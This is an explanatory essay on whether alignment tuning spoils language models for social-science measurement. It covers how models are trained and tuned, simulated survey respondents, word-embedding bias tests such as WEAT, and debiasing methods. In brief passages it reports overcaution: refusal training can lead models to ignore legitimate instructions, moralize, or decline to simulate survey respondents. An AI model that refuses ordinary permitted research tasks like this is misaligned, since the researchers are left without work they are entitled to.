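# Does alignment tuning destroy language models' value for measuring society?

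## How can a language model measure a society, and what does alignment tuning change?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, from which it picks up regularities in how people argue, describe one another and pass judgement. Social scientists have therefore begun to use language models alongside surveys and experiments to identify the attitudes in a body of text, simulate people answering a questionnaire, or estimate what the public thinks. But the models most people use have been through further training, called alignment tuning, which makes them follow instructions and give answers that people, or the developers themselves, prefer. Developers have good reasons for this tuning, but it also changes the model as a measuring instrument, and social scientists usually have no say in how.

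### From a corpus to a base model

Training begins with a corpus, a large body of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction to language models for researchers, explains that the corpus usually includes web pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives billions of them, along with books, academic papers, encyclopedias and program code. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

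The model is then repeatedly given a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software calculates a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, so the penalty is large when that probability was low. It then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the penalty.

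Next-token prediction pushes a model toward the frequencies in its corpus, which makes its probabilities something like a measurement. Suppose that "the senator finished" is followed by "his" in seven passages out of ten and by "her" in the other three. A model that gives "his" a probability of 0.7 and "her" 0.3 receives an average penalty of 0.61. If it instead gives "his" 0.9 and "her" 0.1, the penalty falls on the seven passages but rises so much on the three that the average increases to 0.76. Every other split also has a higher average penalty than 0.7 and 0.3. Anyone who can read the model's probabilities can therefore tell roughly how often people wrote one word rather than the other. Whether these frequencies in the text also describe the people behind it is a separate question.

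A model that has had only this training is a base model. It simply continues text, so if you type in a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as on an exam paper. It also reproduces whatever was in its training text. Online text contains so much bias, false information and hate speech that *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) calls naive mimicry of it "unacceptably dangerous for most use cases".

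### What alignment tuning adds

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after the base stage. Alignment tuning is the part that shapes how the model responds to people. Some other parts have little to do with manners or values. For instance, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which improves performance on tasks such as mathematics and code, where an answer is right or wrong.

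Alignment tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to predict each response token by token, with the same penalty as in pretraining. Early systems used about 13,000 demonstrations by human writers, according to Barolo. Current ones often use millions, some of them generated by other models.

Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators rank several responses to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings by scoring responses, and further training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a reward model. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, explains that each DPO example contains a prompt, a preferred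 response and a less-preferred one, and that training raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the other. Developers limit how far the model drifts from its starting point, but neither method rewards a model for giving an answer as often as people give it.

Developers also include refusals in the examples for supervised fine-tuning, pairing offensive or unsafe requests with responses that decline them. Lyman and colleagues note that refusal training can make a model ignore legitimate instructions or moralize about the topic.

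Alignment tuning requires somebody to decide which responses are good. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a commercial model released in September 2026, the aim of post-training is an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the company's constitution, a document on how the model should act. Anthropic also hires crowd workers to select the responses they prefer. Lyman and colleagues call such decisions normative and point out that the needs of social science do not drive them.

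The line between base training and post-training has blurred. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented every stage of training for a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Late in base training, they mixed in instruction data and worked-out reasoning to prepare the models for post-training. A base model trained this way reflects more than ordinary web text.

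### The chain from society to reading

Language models measure a society indirectly. Some of what people write ends up in a corpus, a model is trained on that corpus, and a researcher prompts or inspects the model to obtain a reading. In *The Third Ambition*, Neuman and Coleman (2026) argue for using language models as scientific instruments and insist on distinguishing the model from its output. In their account, nobody observes the learned distribution itself, only the samples that particular prompts draw from it.

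Errors enter between society and corpus because written text doesn't represent everyone equally. Neuman and Coleman list the familiar skews: too much English, too much from industrialized Western countries, and too little from people who are offline or whose traditions are oral. Filtering adds less visible skews, since it can remove whole varieties of language. What people write online also differs from what they do elsewhere. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, favour simulation but count this gap among its basic obstacles. The corpora of commercial models also include much that no survey researcher would have sampled. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than ten trillion tokens of text, including licensed collections, software code, mathematical data, chats from users who allow it, and synthetic text from other models. Part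 of the "society" in such a corpus is therefore earlier AI output, some of it probably from models that had already been tuned.

Training also loses and distorts information. A model is far smaller than its corpus, and Neuman and Coleman borrow the writer Ted Chiang's comparison to a blurry JPEG, a compressed image that keeps the outlines but loses the detail. They add that modest differences in the mathematics of training could produce distinctly different models from the same data. Alignment tuning then changes the compressed model further.

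The wording of the prompt, its language, the order of the answer options and the rule for picking tokens can all distort the measurement. It is often hard to tell whether an error comes from the measurement or from an earlier step, such as the training data. For example, models' answers to questionnaires on cultural values tend to fall near those of Western populations, and one well-known explanation is the training data. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) attributes this mainly to the instrument, which projects answers to ten English questions onto a two-dimensional map of human answers. The training data may still contribute, but a skewed result alone does not show that it does.

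The same caution applies to tuning, because a mismatch between an aligned model and a human survey could arise at any step between the society and the model's answers. Comparing an aligned model with the base model it was built from isolates the effect of tuning much better, since the two share a corpus. Such pairs are scarce among the leading models. Anthis and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers had released most of the best models without public base versions, and Ettinger and colleagues mention the Chinese model Qwen 3 32B as one that lacks a public base version.

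### One question, three readings

Interviewers for the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, read respondents the statement that, on the whole, men make better political leaders than women do. Respondents can agree strongly, agree, disagree or disagree strongly. A researcher can use a language model to study attitudes to that statement in three ways.

Researchers can measure an association without asking a question. They use a word embedding, which gives each word a list of numbers learned from a corpus, so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. They then compute whether "leader", "senator" and "minister" are closer to "man" and "he" than to "woman" and "she". Researchers commonly measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, which is near 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The difference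 between the average cosine for the male words and the average for the female words shows how strongly these roles are associated with one gender in the corpus, but it can't be converted into a percentage of people who hold that view.

Simulating respondents is closer to running an ordinary survey. The researcher writes a short description of a person, such as a 58-year-old retired farmer from Kansas who goes to church every week, adds the statement and its four options, and records the model's answer. Repeating this with a thousand descriptions, in proportions that match the population, produces a silicon sample, which the researcher tabulates like any other survey sample. The researcher can also look up the token probabilities of the four options, which give a whole response distribution for each description.

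To get an estimate, researchers ask the model, without role-play, what share of American adults would choose each option. The model outputs four percentages, called a stated distribution.

A model's simulated answers and the percentages it states can differ for reasons other than noise. An aligned model might reject a statement no matter which person it is asked to simulate, yet still estimate roughly correctly the share of Americans who agree with it, much as a person can hold an opinion while knowing that the neighbours do not share it. Tuning can therefore change the simulated answers without changing the estimate, so a study of one cannot replace a study of the other.

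A reading's fidelity is how closely it matches the responses of the people it represents. In 2023, the political scientist Lisa Argyle and her coauthors introduced a more demanding notion, algorithmic fidelity. Lyman and colleagues, including Argyle, repeat the definition: the degree to which "the complex patterns of relationships between ideas, attitudes, and socio-cultural contexts" in a model mirror those within a range of human subpopulations. A model with high algorithmic fidelity contains many distributions of opinion instead of one average, and a suitable description of a group, such as Black immigrants or female Republicans, brings out that group's distribution.

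The original definition set four conditions but gave no numerical threshold for any of them. First, readers must be unable to tell the model's text from human text. Second, they must be able to infer from an answer what sort of person was described to the model. Third, the answer must follow naturally from that description in form, tone and content. Fourth, the relations among ideas, demographics and behaviour must match those in human data.

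### An error for an assistant, data for a sociologist

Suppose that a third of a country believes men make better leaders. An assistant that repeats this belief to millions of users does harm, so its developer has good reason to train the belief away. But a sociologist who wants to use the model to predict how voters will receive a woman candidate needs it to reflect how common the belief is. Lyman and colleagues argue that the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless", developers' usual stated aims, therefore depends on the task, and that an accurate reflection of prejudice is helpful to someone who studies prejudice.

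The conflict also extends to plain facts. Lyman and colleagues quote a 2023 toxicity benchmark whose designers accept that a statement about racial differences in unemployment can be correct but still want models to handle it with caution. Anthis and colleagues give an example from business research: men held 90 percent of Fortune 500 chief executive posts in 2024, but a model trained to avoid stereotypes may assume equal numbers of men and women. A simulation of business leadership built on that model would then start with the wrong proportions.

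A biased model is not necessarily a better instrument for measuring society. Anthis and colleagues distinguish social bias from simulation bias, which they define as systematic inaccuracy in representing a group. They give the example of American pharmacists, who used to be mostly men but are now 60 percent women. A model that keeps producing male pharmacists is both stereotyped and inaccurate. An accurate simulation also has to reproduce a group's mistaken opinions, such as any false beliefs English people hold about the French.

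Neuman and Coleman write that strong alignment may be essential in a product but is an obstacle for social science, and that researchers who treat aligned models as mirrors of culture risk mistaking "curated civility for genuine consensus". Lyman and colleagues are less critical of tuning. They do not assume that base models are better, since these may be harder to direct and more prone to harmful text. Their position is easier to defend, because researchers cannot measure anything with a model that does not respond to the question.

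### What "destroy" could mean

Alignment tuning could ruin a measurement in several ways, and a model may show one without the others. Refusal is the easiest to notice. A model asked for the Kansas farmer's answer may instead apologize or write a paragraph on equality. This leaves the researcher with missing data, which does more harm if refusals cluster on certain descriptions, because the remaining answers then form a skewed sample.

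A shifted average is easier to miss. If 30 percent of a population agree with the statement but only 10 percent of the simulated respondents do, nothing in the resulting table looks wrong. If the shift is the same size in every group, comparisons between groups still hold, and a modest human survey could measure the shift. If its size varies between groups, those comparisons are distorted too.

The spread of answers can shrink while the average stays the same. If the four options are scored from 1 to 4 and a population divides evenly among them, the mean is 2.5. A silicon sample that splits evenly between 2 and 3 has the same mean but includes no one with a strong opinion. Entropy measures the spread as −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each option. Here it falls from 2 bits to 1, and it would reach zero if all the simulated respondents gave the same answer. Research on polarization or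 small minorities depends on the answers missing from such a sample.

A model loses steerability when changing the description no longer changes its answers, so that it gives identical answers for the farmer from Kansas and a graduate student from Boston. A subtler failure is to answer as a caricature of each. Tuning might help steerability as easily as harm it, since a model trained to follow instructions has at least practised acting on a description, whereas a base model may continue the description as the opening of a short story.

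A model can match a population's answers to every single question and still get the relations between answers wrong. World Values Survey interviewers also ask whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Suppose that 30 percent of a population agree with each statement and, because they are largely the same people, 24 percent agree with both. If simulated respondents agree with each statement at the correct rate but independently of the other, only 9 percent will agree with both, and a sociologist looking for sexism as a connected outlook would find almost no sign of it. If the simulated answers were too strongly correlated instead, the sample would contain too many ideologues. Algorithmic fidelity is mainly about these relations, and comparing averages one question at a time cannot detect their loss.

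## How do word embeddings measure attitudes, and how far can they be trusted?

Word embeddings are much simpler than chat models and can be trained without alignment tuning. A researcher can train them on a chosen body of text, such as the books of a single decade, and measure which jobs or qualities the writers linked with which groups of people. Most of the studies that established the method appeared between 2016 and 2020. Later work has extended it to newer models and questioned how to interpret its results.

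### From co-occurrence to vectors

An embedding algorithm learns about a word from the words around it. Word2vec, the most widely used, moves a window of several words through the corpus and, in its skip-gram version, learns to predict which words appear near the word at the centre. *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence* (Rekabsaz, West and colleagues, 2018) describes the arithmetic. Each word has two lists of numbers, one for its appearances at the centre and one for its appearances as a neighbour. The algorithm multiplies the centre list of "nurse" by the neighbour list of "she", number by number, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability that the pair comes from the corpus. Training raises this probability for pairs that occur in the corpus and lowers it for pairs whose second word the algorithm drew at random. GloVe, another common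 algorithm, starts from a table of how often each word appears near every other, then looks for lists whose summed products approximate the logarithms of those counts.

Two words can have similar vectors even if they never appear together. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, give the example of "doctor" and "lawyer", whose vectors are close because both words occur near "work" and "job". Stereotypes enter in the same way, without anyone labelling words as male or female. Each context that "nurse" shares with "she" or "her" moves its vector slightly toward those of feminine words, while contexts that "engineer" shares with "his" move its vector toward those of masculine words.

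### Two formulas for an association

Psychologists have long used the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words into paired categories. Most people are faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how closely people link the ideas. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) replaced reaction times with cosine similarities between word embeddings and called the result the Word Embedding Association Test. *Science* published the final version in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

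The test needs two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. To test for gender stereotypes about work, X and Y could be two sets of occupations, with male words in A and female words in B. Each target word w receives a score:

s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

The effect size then compares the two target lists:

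d = (average s in X − average s in Y) ÷ standard deviation of s across X and Y together

In an invented example, "engineer" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the male words and 0.20 with the female words, so its score is 0.10. "Mechanic" scores 0.14, "nurse" −0.12 and "librarian" −0.04. "Engineer" and "mechanic" average 0.12, and "nurse" and "librarian" average −0.08, a difference of 0.20. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.105, gives an effect size of 1.9, close to the maximum of 2.

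To check whether chance could explain the difference, the test divides the target words between X and Y in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the one observed. Four words can be divided in only six ways, so even this near-perfect separation has a p-value of one in six. Longer lists can give much stronger evidence. With 25 flowers and 25 insects, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues obtained an effect size of 1.50 and a p-value below one in ten million.

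The study used a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text and took its word lists from earlier psychological studies, which left little room to pick words that suited the hypothesis. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41. Male names were more closely associated with career words and female names with family words, with an effect size of 1.81. An online study of 38,797 people had found an effect size of only 0.72 for the same gender comparison.

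That gap doesn't show that the web is more sexist than people are. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues point out that the "subjects" in their test are words, so its effect sizes have a different meaning than in tests of people. The effect size measures how cleanly two lists separate, not how strong the association is. In the invented example, dividing all four scores by ten would leave it at 1.9, because the standard deviation would shrink tenfold too. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also advises caution, citing a 2019 proof by Kawin Ethayarajh and coauthors that the test systematically overestimates bias. The test also doesn't isolate unconscious attitudes. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that it mixes them with openly held opinions.

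Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, wanted to follow stereotypes over time and used a measure that does not divide by the spread. They average the vectors of the male words to get v₁ and those of the female words to get v₂. For a list of neutral words, such as occupations, they then compute the relative norm difference:

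Σ (‖m − v₁‖ − ‖m − v₂‖)

Here m is the vector of a neutral word, the double bars mean straight-line distance, and the sum covers the whole list. A positive result means the list is closer to the female words. If "nurse" is 1.10 from the male average and 0.98 from the female average, it contributes +0.12. "Engineer", at 1.02 and 1.09, contributes −0.07, and "teacher", at 1.05 and 1.03, contributes +0.02. The total is +0.07, a slight lean toward women. Using cosine similarity instead hardly changes the results. The two versions correlated above 0.95 in most of the comparisons Garg and colleagues ran.

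### A century of American stereotypes

To study the past, Garg and colleagues used one embedding for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Other researchers had trained these embeddings on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. To study the present, they used word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues first checked the scores against employment figures. In a preprint with the same title (2017), they reported an r-squared of 0.46 between the gender scores of occupations in Google News and women's share of their workers in 2015, meaning that a straight-line relationship with one accounts for 46 percent of the variation in the other. The journal version puts women's share on a different scale and gives 0.499. Using a different embedding and formula, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.90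 for 50 occupations, equivalent to an r-squared of 0.81, so the match depends considerably on such choices.

The historical match was looser. A single line fitted to all the decades had an r-squared of 0.236, and letting the line shift each decade raised this only to 0.298. The small improvement suggests that a given score corresponds to roughly the same share of women in every decade, which is useful to historians. The average score of the occupations moved steadily toward neutral between the 1950s and the 1990s as more women entered them.

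An embedding that matches employment figures could reflect attitudes or merely facts about who does which job. The preprint tested this with crowd workers' ratings of how strongly people stereotype each occupation as male or female. Taken separately, the ratings had an r-squared of 0.66 with the embedding scores, compared with 0.41 for women's actual share of each occupation. When both went into the same regression, the ratings remained significant (p below 0.00001) but women's share did not (p above 0.2), so the employment figures added no detectable information beyond the stereotype ratings.

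Stereotypes and employment overlap so much that a regression on a limited list of occupations cannot separate them cleanly, and a non-significant result does not prove that employment has no influence. Garg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method in the journal version. They calculated how far each occupation's embedding score departed from what its share of women predicted, did the same for the crowd ratings, and found that the two sets of departures correlated at 0.81. When people think of an occupation as more male than it is, its embedding score tends to err in the same direction, which makes the score useful for studying attitudes, though it would be a flaw in a measure of employment.

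There are no census data on adjectives, so Garg and colleagues compared the embedding scores with old surveys in which people had rated 230 adjectives, such as "headstrong" and "fickle", for their association with men or women. The ratings from 1977 and 1990 were significantly related to the embedding scores of the corresponding decades, but the r-squared was as low as about 0.1. Such scores may reveal a trend across hundreds of adjectives but are weak evidence about any one of them. The adjectives most associated with women in 1910 included "charming", "placid" and "delicate", which sound like period stereotypes. The list for 1990 has "maternal" and "caring" but also "morbid" and "artificial", and Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into individual rankings.

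The study correlated each decade's adjective scores with those of every other decade. The decades up to the 1960s resembled one another, as did the decades from the 1970s on, and the scores changed more between the 1960s and 1970s than between any other neighbouring decades. This change coincided with the height of the American women's movement. After 1960, words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", became more closely associated with women, while words for physical appearance showed no significant trend. The study was exploratory, and the timing alone can't show that the movement caused the shift.

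Using the same method, Garg and colleagues found that the adjectives closest to Asian surnames changed from "barbaric" and "monstrous" in 1910 to "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990. An embedding can measure attitudes to a group only if some words reliably identify that group. They could not include Black Americans, because their surnames overlap too much with those of White Americans.

### Culture as a set of directions

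Sociologists have used embeddings to study more than bias. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans build what they call cultural dimensions from pairs of opposites. For class, they subtract the vector for "poor" from the vector for "rich", do the same with pairs such as "poverty" and "affluence", and average the differences to get an axis. The cosine between this axis and the vector for "opera" measures how strongly the corpus associates opera with the upper class.

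In their 2018 preprint, Kozlowski and colleagues checked the method against a survey in which 398 Americans rated 59 items, including foods, sports and first names, on scales for gender, class and race. With the Google News embedding, the correlation with the survey ratings was 0.88 for gender. Across four embeddings, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.60 for class and from 0.17 to 0.70 for race. The lowest value for race came from Google Books, the source of their historical data. They suggest it was low because technical and scientific books contain few racial associations, and because converting the text to lower case left them with fewer pairs of opposites.

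The embedding reproduced people's associations, including mistaken ones. Black musicians in Detroit helped create techno, but both the survey respondents and the embedding placed it toward the white end of the scale. Kozlowski and colleagues therefore see little reason for a cultural analyst to debias an embedding.

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) trained a separate embedding on each decade of twentieth-century American books and compared several axes of class, including affluence, education, status and cultivated taste. The words that marked someone as upper or lower class kept changing, but the angles between the axes changed very little, except that education became closely tied to affluence. A preprint of the paper also compares books published in the United States and Britain between 1890 and 1910. Because the two countries share a language, the same pairs of opposites can define the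 axes in both, so differences in the markers of class and gender show up as differences in where words fall on those axes.

These angles show how ideas are related in a body of text, but not whether the same people hold them. An embedding combines every writer's use of a word into one vector. If half the writers admire bankers and half despise them, "banker" may end up in the middle, as it would if nobody cared. Researchers can train a separate embedding for each group if they know who wrote what and have enough text from each, but each embedding can still hide disagreement within its group.

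### Which beliefs embeddings recover

*When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) is the broadest check on the method. Joseph and Morgan surveyed 247 people about 57 identities, such as "judge", "toddler" and "thug", on seventeen dimensions. These covered how good, powerful and active such people are, their age and gender, their likely race or ethnicity, and how strongly each identity brings to mind institutions such as medicine or the family. They then compared the answers, and three existing sets of survey data, with measurements from twelve public embeddings, using most of the established formulas.

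The average correlation was 0.32. The choice of formula made little difference, and the choice of embedding mattered less than the subject. Embeddings recovered links to institutions best and did well on gender, but poorly on race and age. One reason is that if respondents give nearly all the identities the same age, an embedding has little variation to match. The variation in the survey answers correlated at 0.91 with how well embeddings recovered a dimension. The results for race therefore partly reflect the choice of identities. Joseph and Morgan note that embeddings might do better on race than on gender if the list were full of racially stereotyped identities with little connection to gender.

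They also tested individual beliefs by checking whether the embedding ranked pairs of identities in the same order as respondents did. It did so for 74.9 percent of the pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Accuracy was almost perfect for extreme beliefs, which people also tend to agree on, and much lower for moderate ones. For example, the embedding matched respondents in placing "thug" and "criminal" among the identities most associated with Black people, but it misplaced "liberal".

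Even 74.9 percent is probably optimistic for historical work, since Joseph and Morgan used whichever method matched the survey best on each dimension, and a historian of the 1920s has no survey to guide that choice. The choice of word list can also weaken results unexpectedly. When Joseph and Morgan defined gender by the words on their own survey scale instead of pairs such as "he" and "she", the correlation fell by about 0.5. Researchers may also never think of the relevant list. An American expert, for example, might not think to test Indian surnames for caste. Partly for this reason, *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) describes an algorithm that searches for biased groups of words automatically. Crowd workers found the biases it detected in three public embeddings largely consistent with human stereotypes.

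### Frequency, topic and other false signals

A word's vector may also depend on how common the word is. If "he" appears more often than "she" in a corpus, and the algorithm places frequent words near one another partly because they are frequent, common occupations would look masculine whatever the writers believed. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists frequency, genre and dialect among the artefacts that can be mistaken for a social attitude.

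Kozlowski and colleagues argued in their preprint that a word's frequency should matter little, because its position changes only if people discuss it differently, not just more often. This is less convincing for rare words, whose vectors depend on a few contexts. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had to drop some African American names for this reason, and Garg and colleagues dropped 70 of 300 adjectives. Kozlowski and colleagues recommend splitting the corpus into twenty parts, training an embedding on each and checking how much an association varies. This can reveal noise, but it can't detect a distortion that recurs in every part.

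Joseph and Morgan tested four factors, including word frequency, that might explain why embeddings rank some beliefs more accurately than others. Together the four accounted for about a third of the variation, and the strongest was how extreme the belief was, so frequency does not seem to be the main source of error in their data. But they did not test whether frequency pushes words toward one gender, so a careful study should still compare words that are about equally common.

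Rekabsaz and colleagues raise a different objection that would apply even with unlimited text. The cosine between "nurse" and "she" depends on all the contexts the two words share, including "midwife" and "matron", which carry information about medical work as well as gender. In an embedding of Wikipedia, the words that contributed most to "CEO" scoring as male included "billionaire" and "Lazard", a bank. Rekabsaz and colleagues instead estimate how often an occupation appears directly beside words such as "she" and "woman". Their measure matched American employment figures better than cosine did in every comparison. But if embeddings follow stereotypes more closely than employment, as Garg and colleagues found, a measure that matches employment better may not measure attitudes better. Surveys of attitudes would be a more suitable benchmark.

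The problem grows when researchers use newer models that represent a whole document as a single vector. Li and colleagues describe such a vector as a mixture of the attitude of interest and everything else, especially the topic. If the attitude part has length 1 and the topic part has length 3, two articles on the same topic with exactly opposite attitudes have a cosine of (−1 + 9) ÷ 10, or 0.8, while two that share an attitude but have unrelated topics have a cosine of 0.1. A researcher who used cosine to measure agreement would get both cases wrong.

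Li and colleagues propose having a language model rewrite each document to keep its topic but remove its attitude, then subtracting the rewritten version's score from the original's. They also want researchers to test a measure on texts whose correct ranking experts agree on, and to show that it adds information beyond topic and length. However, an aligned model might soften or drop more than it was asked to when rewriting.

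### Newer models and the effect of tuning

A modern language model also contains an embedding, a table that turns each token into a vector before the rest of the model processes it. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) applied the method of opposites to this table in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. It compared the positions of 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, with ratings from 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the scale. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

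The Gemma models had been instruction-tuned, so tuning leaves many human associations in the embedding table. The study did not compare the tuned models with their base versions, so it did not measure how much tuning changes those associations. The table is also only the first stage of the model, so an association could remain there without appearing in the model's answers.

The study also found that the scales are linked. When Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline moved the vector of "winter" toward "beautiful", the model became more likely to call winter kind. These side effects were larger when the two directions were closer. Human ratings are linked in a similar way, since people who call something soft also tend to call it kind. A word's kindness score therefore partly measures general goodness. These links also make it hard to remove one association, such as gender, without changing others.

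Researchers who train word2vec or GloVe on their own corpus avoid alignment tuning altogether. The algorithm only learns to predict or reproduce which words occur together, without human rankings, a reward model or examples of refusals. Vectors trained on a collection of 1920s novels don't change when a company retunes its chat model, and other researchers can check them by repeating the training. The same approach extends to language models trained only on historical text, which can also answer questions. Alignment tuning can still affect the results if researchers use a text-embedding model that a company built from a tuned language model, or a corpus of recent web pages, some of which aligned models wrote.

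## Does debiasing word embeddings destroy the measurement?

The argument over whether to correct a model's associations began before chat models, in the summer of 2016. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues showed in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that the Google News embedding completes the analogy in the title with "homemaker", and they described an algorithm for removing such associations. Researchers who wanted to study the associations objected within weeks. Garg and colleagues later used the same kind of stereotype as data on a century of American attitudes. If they had debiased their embeddings first, their gender scores would have been close to zero in every decade.

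### Debias the tool or the society?

Bolukbasi and colleagues were worried about products that use word embeddings. They imagine a search engine that uses an embedding to rank computer science doctoral students' web pages. If two pages differed only in the names John and Mary, the engine would rank John's first, because the embedding places male names closer to computing terms. This would make women in the field harder to find and could widen the existing gender gap.

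They then consider the objection that if embeddings merely reflect society, perhaps "one should attempt to debias society rather than word embeddings". They reply that computer systems increasingly rely on embeddings, so less biased ones might reduce bias in society in a small way, and that machine learning should at the very least not amplify it. They concede that the associations could be useful statistics in some applications, where the original embedding might be kept, but recommend erring on the side of neutrality.

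Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, who developed the Word Embedding Association Test, were sceptical of debiasing and wrote that "eliminating bias is eliminating information". In their example, a program that screens job applicants should not use stereotypes about occupations, but a historian needs those stereotypes to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did a job. They also doubted that anyone could specify which associations to remove, because ideas of prejudice change over time and differ between cultures. They found that embeddings reproduce the greater stigma of mental illness compared with physical illness, and asked who should decide whether to correct it. They preferred to leave the associations in place and control how a system acts on them.

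Bryson (2016), one of the coauthors, asked in a blog post whether technology companies should set new norms for language. Bryson wanted to use AI to measure bias so that people could change their culture deliberately, and contrasted this with making AI a source of "injected subliminal cultural change".

The historian Ben Schmidt (2016), in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?*, was less impressed by this caution because, in his view, telling engineers to consult ethicists before they change an embedding would in practice mean telling them to do nothing. He also suggested a possible compromise, which is to distribute the original vectors and let users debias their own copies. A search company could then debias its copy while historians kept the original. That would settle most of the dispute, although Schmidt doubted that many users would bother to debias.

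### How hard debiasing works

Hard debiasing, the stricter of the two algorithms that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed, starts from ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "Mary" and "John". It subtracts one word's vector from the other's in each pair. The ten differences do not all point in the same direction, partly because words have other uses, as in "man the station". The algorithm therefore computes their first principal component, the direction that accounts for the most variation among them, and scales it to length 1. This is the gender direction, g. The gender reading of a word with vector w is w·g, the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in w and g.

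Next, someone has to decide which words should be neutral. "Brother" and "queen" have a gender by definition, so they should keep it. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked out 218 such words using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier to find more, bringing the list to 6,449 of three million words. They treated the rest as neutral and acknowledged that the choice is subjective.

The algorithm then neutralizes each neutral word by subtracting its component along g:

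w′ = w − (w·g)g

It rescales the result to length 1. Finally, it equalizes pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". "Babysit" may be closer to "grandmother" for reasons that g does not capture, so the algorithm gives both vectors the average of their non-gender parts and places the two words at equal distances on either side of zero along g. Every neutral word is then equally similar to both words. This step also removes legitimate differences, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb meaning to exempt someone from a new rule.

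A toy example shows how words can stay grouped after the subtraction. Suppose each vector has three numbers, and the first is the word's position along g, with positive values on the female side. "Nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). Both have a gender reading of 0.6, and their cosine is 0.36 + 0.512, or about 0.87. Subtracting the gender component leaves (0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.64, 0.48), which rescale to (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). Both gender readings are now zero, but the cosine has only fallen to 0.80. "Engineer", at (−0.6, 0, −0.8), becomes (0, 0, −1), which has a cosine of 0 with "nurse" and −0.6 with "receptionist". Sorting the three words into two groups by similarity still puts "nurse" with "receptionist" and leaves "engineer" on its own.

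The method passed its developers' tests. They generated 150 analogies from the pair "she" and "he" and asked crowd workers to judge them. The share that a majority of workers called stereotyped fell from 19 percent before hard debiasing to 6 percent after. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the debiased one with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed.

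### What survives

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for the stereotypes elsewhere in the debiased vectors. They compared the hard-debiased Google News embedding and gender-neutral GloVe (Zhao et al., 2018) each with its ordinary version. Gender-neutral GloVe is trained to push gender information into the last number of each vector, which users can then drop. Gonen and Goldberg set aside words such as "mother" and labelled the rest male or female by their position on the line between "he" and "she" in the ordinary version.

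For the first test, they used a clustering algorithm to sort the vectors of the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups by similarity alone. Random sorting would match the labels about half the time. They also calculated what share of a word's nearest neighbours had male labels and correlated this with the word's original gender reading. Lastly, they trained a classifier on 1,000 labelled words and had it predict the labels of 4,000 others.

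| Test | Google News: original | Google News: hard-debiased | GloVe: ordinary | GloVe: gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

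Neither method came close to removing the pattern. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) repeated the clustering test in Dutch. Hard debiasing lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points in any embedding.

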